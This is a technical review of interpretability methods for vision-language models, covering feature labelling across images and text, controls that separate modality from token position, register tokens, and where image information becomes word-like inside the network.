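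Structured training raised the rate of agreement at every layer, but it left far fewer latents with a meaning in both modalities. At layer 15, their share fell from 68% to 40%, while the vision-only share rose from 27% to 58%. As a result, the share of all described latents that agreed across modalities fell at three of the four layers. The higher rate of agreement might reflect better concepts, or the method may have turned some latents with conflicting meanings into vision-only ones.

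### Predicting activations from a description

Simulation tests whether a description predicts when the feature fires. A model uses the description to predict the feature's activation on each token, and the researcher correlates these predictions with the real activations. Xu and colleagues' explainer for neurons in vision-language models uses this approach.

Simulation can also test agreement directly, if the description comes from one modality and the predictions are for the other. Suppose latent A's text examples lead to the description "benches", and the predictions cover three patches and three words:

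| | Bench patch | Grass patch | Sky patch | "bench" | "grass" | "sky" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Real | 0 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 1.0 for the words and −0.5 for the patches, so the description fits these words perfectly but is wrong for the patches. Pooling all six would give a correlation of 0.29, which would hide the difference. A latent that represents benches in both modalities would score well in each. This method doesn't require a model to judge whether two phrases mean the same thing, although the model making the predictions can still be wrong.

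In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) test a feature's description on images without using correlations. A segmentation model marks the patches that fit the description, and they measure how much these overlap with the patches where the feature is active. They use only the feature's top five images, so a description such as "animal" isn't penalized for the thousands of animal pictures that don't activate the feature.

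Another of their tests partly addresses that weakness. They give the description to an image generator and use the area under the ROC curve to measure how well the feature's activation separates the generated images from random ones. This tests whether the description leads to new images that activate the feature, which the original top examples can't show.

### Using text labels for image tokens

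Researchers have already labelled many SAE features for text-only language models. If those labels also apply to image tokens, researchers don't need to describe the images. Chen, Gallifant and colleagues tested this in a write-up they call a work in progress. They took SAEs trained on the text model Gemma-2B and applied them to image tokens in a LLaVA model built on it. They removed features that occurred in more than 1,000 pictures overall, then looked for the features that occurred most often among 100 pictures from each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100.

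Feature labels matched the pictures better in later layers. In 100 pictures of dolphins, the most common feature at layer 0 occurred in 30 and had a label about cooking recipes and server deployment. The most common feature at layer 10 occurred in 88 and had a label about underwater animals and marine research. But a feature with a poorly matching label could occur just as consistently. At layer 12, a feature labelled as cloud computing occurred in 89 of the 100 pictures of clouds.

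The feature may mean different things in text and in images. Alternatively, its label may be too narrow, and the feature may respond to the word "cloud" in any sense, which the model then connects with pictures of the sky. The second explanation is plausible because an SAE trained on an instruction-tuned version of Gemma had a feature labelled as the word "cloud" in various contexts, and that feature occurred in 80 of the pictures. Testing the feature on sentences about the weather, and on sentences about data centres that avoid the word "cloud", would help show which explanation is right.

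Chen and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could use the SAE features to identify an image's class almost as well as LLaVA's image encoder. This shows that the features keep information about the image, but not that their labels are right. For example, a feature labeled "cooking recipes" that fired only on dolphins would still help the classifier identify dolphins.

Kravets and colleagues instead train the model to produce image tokens that a labelled text SAE can reconstruct. They keep the image encoder and the language model fixed and train only the projector, the matrix that turns the encoder's output into image tokens. Their loss is the usual one for predicting the right text, plus the squared error between each image token's vector in the first five layers and the SAE's reconstruction of it.

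A matching rate measures agreement between images and text. At each layer, a judging model is given the labels of the three latents with the highest activations on a picture and decides whether at least one describes something visible in it. With DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B, the added loss roughly tripled the average rate. The rate was 63% on ordinary pictures and 58% on a set that included sketches, paintings and clip art. The test is lenient because only one of the three labels at each layer has to match. Giving the judge labels from a different picture would show how often it accepts one by chance.

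How much of the agreement this training creates seems to depend on the language model. Without the added loss, the text SAE began to reconstruct image tokens well in the last layers of the Gemma models, so some agreement already existed and the training moved it to earlier layers. In LLaMA-3.1-8B without the loss, the text SAE never reconstructed image tokens well and their matching rate stayed low in every layer, so the training created most of the agreement.

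The added loss doesn't specify which latents a picture should activate. A projector could satisfy it by mapping pictures of dogs to a combination of latents for tax law. The loss for predicting text discourages this, because the fixed language model has to produce the word "dog" from the projector's tokens. The fit between labels and pictures is still a real finding, but it is about the retrained model. An ordinary LLaVA with the same language model may represent pictures quite differently.

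Kravets and colleagues also tried to make the model describe a different object by adding that object's text direction to the original object's patches. With DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B, this scored 1.46 out of 2 after the special training and 0.06 without it. They steered in the first three layers, where ordinary image tokens don't yet fit the text SAE, so the low score doesn't show whether the same directions would work in later layers of the ordinary model.

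### Steering a feature and asking the model what it sees

A feature's top examples can mislead a model asked to describe the feature, because they contain more than the feature responds to. The model may well answer "bench" when shown photographs of park benches with the grass highlighted. Ferrando and colleagues instead give a vision-language model a plain white image, add one SAE feature's direction to every position in a middle layer of the image encoder, and ask the model to describe what the image highlights.

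They also had the model describe each feature from its top examples, which is the usual method, and looked at the 300 features where the two methods differed most in how well the description matched the active patches. Many of these were background features that the usual method had described as animals. For one, the usual method gave "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering gave a description of intertwining branches with dark berries. With Gemma 3, the usual method made this kind of mistake for 125 of the 300 features when a heatmap showed the active patches, but for only 23 when the inactive patches were hidden. Because the researchers picked features with large differences, these numbers don't give the error rate for features in general, but they suggest that hiding the inactive patches prevents most of these mistakes.

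To check that the descriptions came from the features, the researchers also steered with random directions of the same length. On 1,000 features, pictures generated from the descriptions from feature steering gave an ROC area of 0.69, compared with 0.44 for random directions, which is slightly worse than chance.

Steering alone was still less accurate than top examples on most measures. Combining steering with the top images worked best, raising the ROC area for Gemma 3 from 0.72 with masked images alone to 0.79. The describing model can also hallucinate. Given a white image and no steering, the 4-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 correctly called it blank, but the 27-billion version described a bird in flight. Larger models gave better descriptions overall, but an unsteered control is still worth running with them.

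The method labels features in an image encoder, which receives no text tokens, so it describes only what a feature means in images. Researchers could apply it to a latent in the language model by adding the latent's direction at the image positions and comparing the model's answer with a summary of the latent's top text examples. However, the added direction might make a word such as "bench" more likely without changing how the model interprets the image.

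### What gets lost in words

Most of these checks turn images into phrases before comparing anything, which favours concepts that have names. A latent for dogs is easy to describe in both modalities, but one for a particular curve or a gradual change in brightness may get a vague phrase or none. The judge in the structured SAE study must give a score of 0 whenever a description is missing. A low score can therefore mean either that the latent has conflicting meanings or that its visual meaning is hard to put into words.

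Descriptions can also make different concepts look the same. If a latent fires on a particular shade of red in images and on political uses of "red" in text, a describing model might summarise both as "red", and the judge would give a perfect score. The judge can also miss a real match when the descriptions differ in detail. It would match "Tall ornate clock tower with pointed spire" to "Big Ben" only if it recognised Big Ben as an example of such a tower.

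Researchers can estimate the judge's error rate by having people rate a sample of the same pairs. They should also measure the chance rate by scoring image phrases against text phrases from unrelated latents. When most of the examples are captioned photographs, many phrases will be about people, animals or buildings, so some unrelated pairs will share a broad category. If 15% of unrelated pairs scored above 0, the 32% agreement at layer 15 of the standard SAE would be only about twice the chance rate.

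## Separating modality from position in the sequence and in the image

When every prompt puts the image first, a feature that responds only to early positions looks visual, and collecting more prompts of the same kind doesn't help. To tell whether the feature responds to position or to images, a researcher has to move the image or put something else in its usual place.

### Neurons that respond to position

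Features of this kind exist in text-only models. Voita and colleagues described them in *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023). While looking for neurons that never activate, they noticed some that activate only at the first few token positions, whatever the text. They then searched for other position-dependent neurons using mutual information, which measures how much knowing a token's position tells you about whether the neuron is active. If a neuron is active at position t in a share p_t of texts, and in a share p of all T positions together, its mutual information with position is

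$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[p_t \log\frac{p_t}{p} + (1-p_t)\log\frac{1-p_t}{1-p}\right]$$

A neuron that is equally active at every position scores 0. Voita and colleagues called a neuron positional if it scored above 0.05. This is a fairly high cut-off, since a neuron active on 30% of tokens in the first half of a text and 10% in the second half scores only about 0.03.

The same measure would mislead on image-first prompts. If a prompt has 576 image tokens followed by 64 text tokens, a neuron that fires on a random half of the image tokens and never on text would score about 0.06 and count as positional, even though it doesn't respond to position. So researchers can mistake modality for position just as easily as the reverse.

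A model gets information about position from two sources. One is its position encoding. Some older language models add a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, which puts position directly into the residual stream. Most current ones, including those inside LLaVA and the Qwen vision-language models, use rotary encoding. Attention compares a "query" vector from one token with a "key" vector from another, and rotary encoding first rotates each by an angle proportional to its token's position. If every position adds 10 degrees, tokens at positions 3 and 7 are rotated 40 degrees relative to each other, and so are tokens at 103 and 107. The comparison therefore depends on the distance between two tokens and not on where the pair sits. (Real models use many rotation speeds at once.)

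The other source of position information is one-way attention. The first token can attend to only one token and the six-hundredth can attend to six hundred, so later layers can roughly estimate position even though rotary encoding never writes it into the residual stream.

A token's position number can also differ from its place in the sequence. Qwen2-VL numbers image tokens by row and column, so a grid of 24 × 24 tokens advances the numbering by 24 steps instead of 576. A researcher testing for position has to decide which of these quantities to vary.

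### A crossed design

The most obvious test is to run the same images and texts in both orders. The table gives invented average activations for two features, A and B.

| Feature | Image first: image tokens | Image first: text tokens | Image last: image tokens | Image last: text tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.9 |

When the image comes first, A and B are identical, and both have a modality score of 0.91. When the image comes last, A scores 0.82 and B scores 0.14.

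To get the modality effect, average each feature's activation on image tokens over both orders and subtract its average on text tokens:

$$A:\ \frac{2.0+1.8}{2}-\frac{0.2+0.4}{2}=1.6 \qquad B:\ \frac{2.0+0.3}{2}-\frac{0.2+1.9}{2}=0.1$$

The early-position effect uses the same four numbers in different pairs. The early tokens are the image tokens when the image comes first and the text tokens when it comes last:

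$$A:\ \frac{2.0+0.4}{2}-\frac{0.2+1.8}{2}=0.2 \qquad B:\ \frac{2.0+1.9}{2}-\frac{0.2+0.3}{2}=1.7$$

Feature A responds to modality and feature B to position. Researchers need to analyze the two orders separately, because pooling them would give B a modality score of 1.15 / 2.20 = 0.52, and many scoring rules would label B cross-modal.

The design works properly only when the image and the text have the same length. With 576 image tokens and 64 text tokens, moving the image to the end shifts it from positions 1–576 to positions 65–640, so it still occupies most of the same positions. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1.0 at positions 1–576 and zero elsewhere. With the image last, it fires on all the text tokens and on 512 of the 576 image tokens. The formulas then give a modality effect of 0.44 and an early-position effect of 0.56, although the feature responds only to position. Padding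 the text to 576 tokens reduces the modality effect to zero.

### What else changes when the image moves

Even when the text and image have equal lengths, swapping their order changes both their positions and the information their tokens can receive. In a causal model, where tokens can't attend to later ones, putting the image last means that text tokens receive nothing from the image, while image tokens can receive information from the text. A's small drop on image tokens, from 2.0 to 1.8, might come from their new position or from the question that now precedes them.

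A third feature, C, fires at 2.0 on text tokens that follow an image, because it responds to image information that attention has copied there, and at 0 on everything else. Its modality and early-position effects are both −1.0, so it looks like a feature for late text. But its overall average falls from 1.0 to 0 when the image moves to the end, while the averages for A and B stay at 1.1. Researchers should therefore also report how the overall average changes with the order. To confirm what C responds to, they could keep the image first and the words unchanged, and swap in a different picture.

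Not every model has this one-way restriction. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average attention from image tokens to text tokens is exactly zero in Qwen2-VL-2B, but above zero in two PaliGemma models, which let image and prompt tokens attend to each other. Shanbhag and colleagues interpret the zero as a sign of textual bias in Qwen2-VL. A simpler explanation is that a causal model must give zero whenever the text follows the image, whatever it has learned. An order swap would be easier to interpret in PaliGemma, because moving the image wouldn't change which prompt tokens can attend to it.

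Models also become less accurate when the image moves to a different place in the sequence. Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, gave three models the same multiple-choice questions, changing only whether the image came before or after the question. The table shows accuracy with the image first, then with the question first.

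| Model | MMStar | RealWorldQA | AI2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 61.6% / 35.5% | 61.8% / 38.2% | 83.6% / 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.1% / 45.3% | 67.8% / 60.0% | 84.5% / 69.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.9% / 44.9% | 71.6% / 65.5% | 88.0% / 78.5% |

Putting the question before the image lowers accuracy by 6 to 26 percentage points. Qwen2.5-VL still uses the image in this order, since it gets only 26.6% on MMStar with no image. Gupta and Gandelsman also copied activations from the image-first run into the question-first run. Copying them in early layers barely helped, but copying them in a narrow band of middle layers restored much of the accuracy. Middle-layer features are therefore likely to behave differently in the two orders, even if they have nothing to do with position itself.

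In *Where the Image Sits*, Zhang (2026) tested four placements on seven models and six datasets, and read each answer directly from the model's probabilities for the option letters.

| Place of the image | Accuracy | Answers that differ from image-first |
|---|---|---|
| Before everything | 70.8% | – |
| Between the instruction and the question | 70.9% | 4.2% |
| Between the question and the options | 67.4% | 18.5% |
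| After everything | 52.2% | 41.0% |

The loss grows with the amount of relevant text that comes before the image. Placing the image after the general instruction causes no loss, because the question and options still follow it. Text tokens may need to receive image information while the model processes them, but a simpler explanation also fits: models may do best with the order they saw most in training. With the image last, the three non-Qwen models lost 30.5 points on average, compared with 9.7 for the four Qwen models. Two of the three non-Qwen models are LLaVA models whose prompt templates force the image to come first, so Zhang had to move their image tokens by hand.

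Zhang is inconsistent about whether distance explains the result. The image is about 45 to 51 tokens from the answer when it comes first and 4 to 6 tokens away when it comes last. In one place, Zhang writes that the study does not vary distance separately from order. Elsewhere, Zhang lists distance among the explanations ruled out, because 14% to 72% of answers still changed between pairs of placements matched for distance. Those pairs show that distance isn't the whole explanation, but it could still contribute.

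These losses matter for the crossed design because a feature for dogs, for example, might stop activating when the image comes last simply because the model has failed to process the picture. This could look like a large position effect. Researchers can reduce the problem by separately analysing the examples that the model answers correctly in both orders. They can also put text on both sides of the image, which gives early and late text tokens in a single prompt.

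### Controls that leave the order alone

A researcher can avoid the unusual order by keeping the prompt's layout and replacing only the image. The simplest version puts 576 tokens of ordinary text in place of the 576 image tokens and keeps the same question after them. Feature B would still average about 2.0 in that block, while feature A would fall to a few tenths. This control is fair to models that have only seen images at the start, since a long text followed by a question is a normal prompt. It can't show what happens to image tokens late in the sequence.

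It also helps to test a feature on a plain grey picture of the same size, which keeps the image tokens, their positions and any markers around them but removes nearly all the visual content. Zhang used one to separate the effect of placement from that of visual content. If Feature A still averages 2.0 on the grey picture, it responds to image tokens in general rather than to particular content such as dogs.

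Researchers can also change the position numbers and leave the tokens where they are. Rotary encoding depends only on the distances between positions, so adding 100 to every number has no effect, and the distances themselves have to change. For example, one could keep the image first but number the text 1–64 and the image 65–640. Each token could still attend to the same tokens as before, but the encoding would indicate that the text came first. A feature that changes after this renumbering depends on the encoding, but one that doesn't may still depend on position through the number of earlier tokens it can draw on. The renumbering also makes some tokens attend to others numbered after them, which creates distances that don't occur in a causal model's training. A gentler version leaves a gap in the numbering between the image and the text.

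#### Replacing individual tokens

Shanbhag and colleagues changed single tokens inside the image block of PaliGemma-3B. For each of 100 images, they chose eight meaningful tokens from the caption and found the image token most similar to each. They then overwrote each image token's vector with the matching caption token's vector before the first layer, leaving everything else unchanged. Other tokens attended more to the altered positions in early, middle and late layers.

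Because the positions stay fixed, position can't explain the increase. Shanbhag and colleagues conclude that the model responds to the modality of the tokens, and argue that meaning can't explain the increase either, since each replacement resembles the original. The argument about meaning is weaker, because image and text vectors are usually far apart, so even the most similar pair may not be very similar. The inserted word also comes from the caption, so it appears twice in the prompt, and some attention heads are known to respond to repeated tokens. A lone word surrounded by patches might also attract attention simply because it is out of place. Inserting a patch from a different picture, and a word that isn't in the caption, would help separate these explanations.

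The experiment measured attention, but its method applies directly to features. If a feature stops activating when a word's vector replaces the patch at position 200, but stays active when another patch's vector replaces it, the feature isn't responding to the position.

#### Separating an image from its markers

Many models mark the start and end of an image with special tokens. Because these markers always accompany images, a feature that seems to respond to images could be responding to the markers instead. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, tested how much models rely on these markers. They paired each picture with a caption that described something else, then asked the model what was in the image or what was in the caption. They measured selectivity, the share of valid answers that came from the requested source minus the share from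 the other source. A model that gives 80% of its valid answers from the requested source scores 0.6.

The experiment was run with the image first and with the text first, and the results were averaged so that a model couldn't score well by always reporting whatever came first. The exception was InstructBLIP, which always receives the image first. But averaging also hides how large the order effect was.

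Hua and colleagues then removed the markers, or swapped them so that the image had the caption's marker and the caption had the image's. In the three models they examined closely, removing the markers lowered selectivity, but not to zero, and swapping them didn't reverse the answers. Models could still report the image accurately in both conditions. Their accuracy in reporting the caption fell to around chance, perhaps because nothing distinguishes a caption from the other text in the prompt once its marker is gone.

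Image tokens are easy to recognise without markers. Hua and colleagues trained a linear classifier on token vectors taken before the language model's first layer, and it separated image tokens from caption tokens perfectly on held-out examples. With rotary encoding, those vectors contain no information about sequence position, so position can't explain the classifier's success. A feature in these models could therefore identify image tokens from the first layer without using their position.

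Marker information does spread to other tokens, however. In another test, the researchers recorded activations at image and caption tokens with the markers present, then inserted those activations into a run without markers. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, selectivity for captions rose from near chance to about 0.6, evidently because the caption tokens had picked up information from their label. A middle-layer feature that fires on caption tokens may therefore represent "this is the caption", which a researcher could easily mistake for "this is text". Swapping the markers while recording the feature would distinguish the two.

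#### Separating an instruction's meaning from its place

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Anchor*, faced a related problem with text tokens. They gave models a picture and a passage that supported different answers, along with an instruction to follow one of them. They then blocked attention between chosen groups of tokens, three layers at a time. Blocking attention from the picture or passage to the instruction made the models much worse at following the right source than blocking it from the picture or passage to the answer. But the instruction comes just before the answer, so its tokens might matter because of where they are.

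To check, the researchers compared two parts of the instruction, both near the answer. One specified which source to use, and the other specified the format, such as a single-word answer. Blocking attention to the part about the source had a large effect, while blocking the part about the format had very little. The result held when they swapped the two parts and when they added a long, general system prompt before or between them.

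These controls separate what an instruction means from how close it is to the answer. All the tokens they compare are text, so they don't separate image from text. But the same method, comparing tokens with different roles in the same place and then exchanging them, would also help test whether a feature that seems to respond to questions is only responding to the end of the prompt.

### Position within the picture

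A feature that fires on only some image tokens is similarly ambiguous. It may respond to a fixed patch, such as the top left corner, whatever appears there. It may respond to an object wherever it is, or to a relation between objects, such as a dog being to the left of a bench. Or it may fire on a patch of plain background because the image encoder has stored information about the whole picture there. Shifting, cropping and mirroring the picture give different results in each case.

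| Change to a picture of a dog to the left of a bench | Fixed patch | Dog | "Dog left of bench" | Whole-picture information on a background patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the scene three patches to the right | Stays in the same grid cell | Moves with the dog | Stays active if both are still visible | Moves with the patch, or to another background patch |
| Crop out the bench | No change | Stays active | Stops | May change, even if its own patch looks the same |
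| Mirror the picture | Stays in the same grid cell | Moves to the mirrored cell | Stops | Stays active on some background patch |

In the 4 × 4 grid from the first section, the dog is in row 2, column 3, at position 7. Shifting the picture one patch to the right moves the dog to position 8, and mirroring the original picture left to right moves it to position 6.

It's best to make shifted versions by taking two overlapping crops from a larger photograph, because sliding a picture sideways leaves an empty strip that can itself activate features. The offset should be a whole number of patches. With the 14-pixel patches of the CLIP encoder in many LLaVA models, a 42-pixel shift moves everything by exactly three patches, while a 20-pixel shift also changes how the patches divide each object. Mirroring a picture left to right reverses any writing in it and doesn't change an object's row. To find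 out whether a feature responds to grass or to the lower rows, a researcher needs a vertical shift, or a picture of a hillside with grass at the top.

These changes all alter a patch's position in both the grid and the sequence. To separate the two, a researcher can shuffle the image tokens after the encoder has processed the picture. CLIP's encoder adds position information to each patch, so the shuffled vectors still carry their original grid positions. A feature that responds to grid position will activate on the same vectors wherever they are moved, while one that responds to sequence position will activate at the same places in the sequence.

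*Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers* (2023) reports a test in which the researchers shuffled the image tokens for 1,000 pictures. They identified the neurons in LLaVA and InstructBLIP most closely connected with particular concepts before and after shuffling, and the two sets were very similar. This is good evidence that those neurons don't depend on the order of tokens within the image. However, every token stayed in the image block, so the test can't rule out that a neuron responds to the block's usual place in the prompt.

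### High-norm patches and register tokens

Some image encoders produce a few patch vectors that are much longer than the rest. Varma and colleagues call them outlier tokens, and they tend to appear on uninformative background such as sky. According to earlier work, the encoder may store information about the whole picture in these patches. Adding register tokens, which don't correspond to any patch, greatly reduces the number of outliers, perhaps because the encoder can store the information there instead.

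If this account is right, a feature that fires on a patch of sky might represent a beach party elsewhere in the picture. The account would also fit the finding by Kravets and colleagues that, with a CLIP encoder, the token that most activated an object's latent was usually outside the object.

In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs on register tokens and on outlier tokens from layer 8 of small versions of DINOv2, then had a vision-language model describe the patches that activated each latent most. The descriptions tended to be of objects and other high-level concepts for register-token latents, and mostly of textures and backgrounds for outlier-token latents. The researchers suggest that outlier tokens act as a "texture sink", which seems to conflict with the idea that they hold information about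 the whole picture.

The method can't really settle this. Outlier tokens usually sit on background, so a model that describes the patches underneath them will describe background, whatever the vectors contain. A much better test would be to change a distant object and check whether the latent's activation on the sky changes. The choice of model is also a concern, because Varma and colleagues studied the smallest DINOv2 model but note that earlier work found these outliers as the models grew to the largest sizes. They counted the longest 2.37% of patch vectors as outliers, so they would have found outliers in any model.

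Their ablation results are hard to interpret too. Removing the five most active register latents lowered the similarity between the original and altered representations by 48.17%, compared with 0.31% for outlier latents. But removing the five least active register latents lowered it by 47.05%. When the choice of latents makes so little difference, the result is weak evidence about what any of them represents. Varma and colleagues reach a similar view, suggesting that disturbing the registers enough causes a general failure. When they replaced register tokens with the tokens' average values, one replacement had almost no effect, while a second lowered similarity by about 0.50.

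When labelling features, it helps to record the norm of each patch vector along with the activations. If a latent fires mainly on vectors with unusually large norms, the image patch at that position is a poor guide to the latent's meaning. Running the same images through an encoder with registers would then show whether the latent's activity moves away from the background.

### Features for spatial relations

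Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, looked for features that represent relations such as "above" and "left of". They began with SAEs trained on the text model LLaMA-3.1-8B and trained them further on activations from LLaVA-More, a vision-language model built on it. They then narrowed down the features in several steps:

1. Keep features whose direction changed a lot in the further training (the quarter with the lowest cosine similarity to their original direction) and whose "visual energy" was above a small threshold. About 5% of features passed.
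2. Keep those that fired more often on questions containing spatial words than on questions in general.
3. Replace the question with a neutral one, such as "Describe the positions of objects in the image", and discard features that stopped firing.

Naghashyar and colleagues explain in an appendix that, despite its name, they calculated "visual energy" on text tokens, because the SAEs they used had been trained further only on text positions. In this model the text always follows the image, so a feature could pass because it responds to image information copied into the question, to the words of the question, or to late positions. Neither visual energy nor a feature's change of direction can distinguish between these explanations.

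The neutral question about "positions of objects" rules out a feature that fires only on the word "left". But the phrase is still spatial language, so a feature for questions about location could activate without any contribution from the picture. Asking the same question with a grey picture would test for this.

Naghashyar and colleagues have stronger evidence that the model uses some of these features. Removing a layer-7 feature at the text tokens lowered accuracy by 15.5 percentage points on statements about one thing being above another, but by only 0.1 points on general questions. Removing random features from the same layer lowered it by 0.9 points. The comparison somewhat favors the chosen feature, because the researchers tested it on examples that strongly activated it, where a random feature may not have been active. Even so, a loss this large and specific suggests that the feature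 matters for judging whether one thing is above another. The result doesn't show whether the feature represents the arrangement in the picture or the relation named in the text.

Mirroring the image can separate those two if the researcher also varies the wording. Suppose a picture shows a dog to the left of a bench, and one version of the prompt asks whether the dog is on the left while another asks whether it is on the right. The table shows how three possible features would respond to each combination of image and prompt.

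| The feature represents | Dog on left, asked about "left" | Dog on left, asked about "right" | Dog on right, asked about "left" | Dog on right, asked about "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog being on the left | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The word "left" | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A match between question and picture | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

All three fire in the first column, the kind of example a search for strong activations would find. Removing any of them could also lower accuracy on spatial questions. Only the first of the three could reasonably be called a visual feature for "left of", and researchers would still need to test that label with other objects.

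### Crossed designs in published classifications

None of the classifications of features by modality described so far uses the full crossed design, in which the same images and texts appear in both orders, with equal lengths, and each order is analyzed separately. A brief search found no examples elsewhere, but it was too limited to rule them out. Several studies include part of the design.

In the LLaVA data that Xu and colleagues used, image tokens always come early in the sequence and text tokens come late. *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (2026) adds a text-only condition. The researchers present the same piece of knowledge through text, an image, or both, and select the neurons that contribute most in each case. Without an image, the text comes at the start of the sequence, and its tokens can't contain information copied from an image. A comparison with image tokens late in the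 sequence is still missing.

*MINER* (2024) sorts neurons by how important they are to image tokens and to text tokens. It assumes that most information stays within its own set of tokens, with only a small part related to the question passing between them, and reports experiments that support this assumption. But even if no information passed between the sets, a neuron that responds to early positions would look visual whenever the image tokens come first.

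The full design wouldn't take much more work than these methods. Xu and colleagues would need to run their 23,000 samples twice and pad the descriptions to the length of the image. Finding a model that handles both orders well would be harder. Qwen3-VL-8B on everyday photographs would be a reasonable place to start, since Gupta and Gandelsman found that moving the image after the question lowered its score there by only 6 points.

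## Finding the layer where image and text representations meet

A feature's label can also depend on where in the network a researcher measures it. A LLaVA-type model takes in an image as vectors and has to turn that information into information about words somewhere before the answer. Features tend to look visual before that point and textual or cross-modal after it. Researchers have reached different answers about which layers this happens in, partly because they measured different things.

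### A text-only model given images

In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) studied a system in which image and text training were unusually well separated. The language model, GPT-J, had been trained only on text, and the image encoder, BEIT, only on images without captions. A linear adapter connecting them was the only part trained on both. It turned each picture into 196 vectors, one per patch, which GPT-J took as input before completing the phrase "A picture of". Either the adapter was turning patches into something like words, or GPT-J was doing so internally.

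To test the adapter, the researchers found the five vocabulary tokens nearest to each of its output vectors. They then used CLIPScore to rate how well those tokens fit the image. The tokens scored 19.17, while tokens near random vectors scored 19.22. GPT-J's captions scored 23.62.

Although the adapter doesn't place a patch near the right words, its outputs could still contain meaning in a form that GPT-J can use immediately. If all image vectors share a large constant part, that part could determine the nearest tokens and hide the differences between patches. The paper's snowboarder picture gives some reason to suspect this, because "+++" is among the five nearest tokens for at least three patches, and "GY" and "Nelson" each appear for at least two. Subtracting the average image vector before looking up the nearest tokens would be a fairer test.

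The evidence from inside GPT-J is stronger. The researchers scored each feed-forward neuron k by its contribution to c, the first noun in the caption:

$$g_{k,c} = Z^k_p\,\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial Z^k_p}$$

Here Z is the neuron's value at patch p, and y is the score the model gives the noun before converting scores into probabilities. If a neuron's value is 3 and each extra unit would raise the noun's score by 0.02, the neuron's own score is 3 × 0.02 = 0.06. The researchers took the 100 highest-scoring neurons for each image and looked up which words each neuron's output makes more likely. One neuron in layer 14 fires on horses and promotes words such as "horses", "ponies" and "ridden".

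About half of the high-scoring neurons promoted mostly readable words. Those words had a CLIPScore of 23.43 with the correct images and 21.74 with randomly assigned ones. Some of this fit comes from how the neurons were selected, because a neuron that raises the score for "horse" is likely to promote related words too. Selection affects two other results less. The neurons' active patches matched hand-outlined objects better than those of random neurons from the same layers. Removing 6,400 top-scoring neurons, about 1.4% of the total, lowered the noun's probability by 80% on average, while removing the same number of random neurons barely changed it.

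Most of the top neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of GPT-J's 28, so the model starts writing image-related words into its residual stream fairly early. Schwettmann and colleagues call these neurons multimodal because they turn image content into related words, not because they fire on both photographs and typed words. The horse neuron would count as visual if classified by what activates it, but as textual if classified by what it writes.

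*How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) uses a similar design with a fixed copy of Gemma-2-2B, for which text SAEs already existed. Because the language model doesn't change, the SAEs' reconstruction error on image tokens shows how far those tokens are from the patterns of ordinary text. The error falls gradually and becomes low only from the middle layers on. The GPT-J neurons were concentrated in earlier layers, but the two results may be compatible. The residual stream is a running sum, so early neurons could add word-like content well before that content makes up most of the vector.

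### Image concepts inside LLaVA-Next

In LLaVA-Next, unlike GPT-J, the language model itself has had training on images. Rajaram and colleagues studied it with three tools.

The researchers first averaged the residual stream over all of an image's tokens and trained linear probes to predict which of 1,000 ImageNet classes the image belonged to. The probes did about as well as classifiers built on dedicated image encoders, at layers throughout the model. The image tokens therefore contain class information even at depths where the model may no longer use it.

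To steer the model, the researchers subtracted the average vector for one class from the average for another and added the difference at every image token. When they steered a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic, with the scene still outdoors. A language model rated each answer's coherence and how far the answer had moved towards the new class, and these ratings agreed well with people's. Steering worked best in the early layers.

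They also trained SAEs at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24, each with about 32,000 latents, an average of five of them active per token. Replacing the image tokens with the SAEs' reconstructions lowered accuracy only slightly on three sets of questions about images, but replacing all tokens lowered it almost to chance. The researchers attribute the larger drop to the difference between their training data, mostly captions, and the multiple-choice questions in the test. Even so, the evidence that the SAEs represent text well is weaker than the evidence for images, and labeling a latent cross-modal depends on both.

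To estimate how many features were multimodal, human raters described each sampled feature's image examples and text examples separately, then judged whether the descriptions matched. The share with matching descriptions rose with depth, for both latents and neurons, but the paper charts the shares without giving percentages. Each layer's sample had only 25 latents. If the true share at some layer were 30%, a sample of that size could easily give anything from 12% to 48%. A general rise across five layers is believable, but the estimate for any one layer is imprecise.

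Finally, the researchers tried to steer image tokens with directions taken from text, using either the output vectors for the class names or the residual stream at those words. Neither did better than random vectors. Directions from images of the same classes worked far better.

### Testing the image-token ablation

Rajaram and colleagues also set the residual stream at every image token to zero, one layer at a time, and rated the coherence of the descriptions. Doing this in early layers ruined the descriptions. After layer 12 it made almost no difference, and they conclude that the image information has moved into text tokens by then.

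Coherence is the wrong measure here because it rates only whether an answer is well formed. The people who checked the ratings chose the more grammatical of two answers. A model that lost the picture at layer 13 could still score well by fluently describing a scene that wasn't in it. The paper reports no accuracy for the ablated model, so the ablation doesn't show that the picture's content survives. The researchers could have checked this with the question sets they used to evaluate their SAEs.

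A residual vector of zero is also unusual, so the collapse in early layers may occur partly because those layers can't handle such input, regardless of what information zeroing removes.

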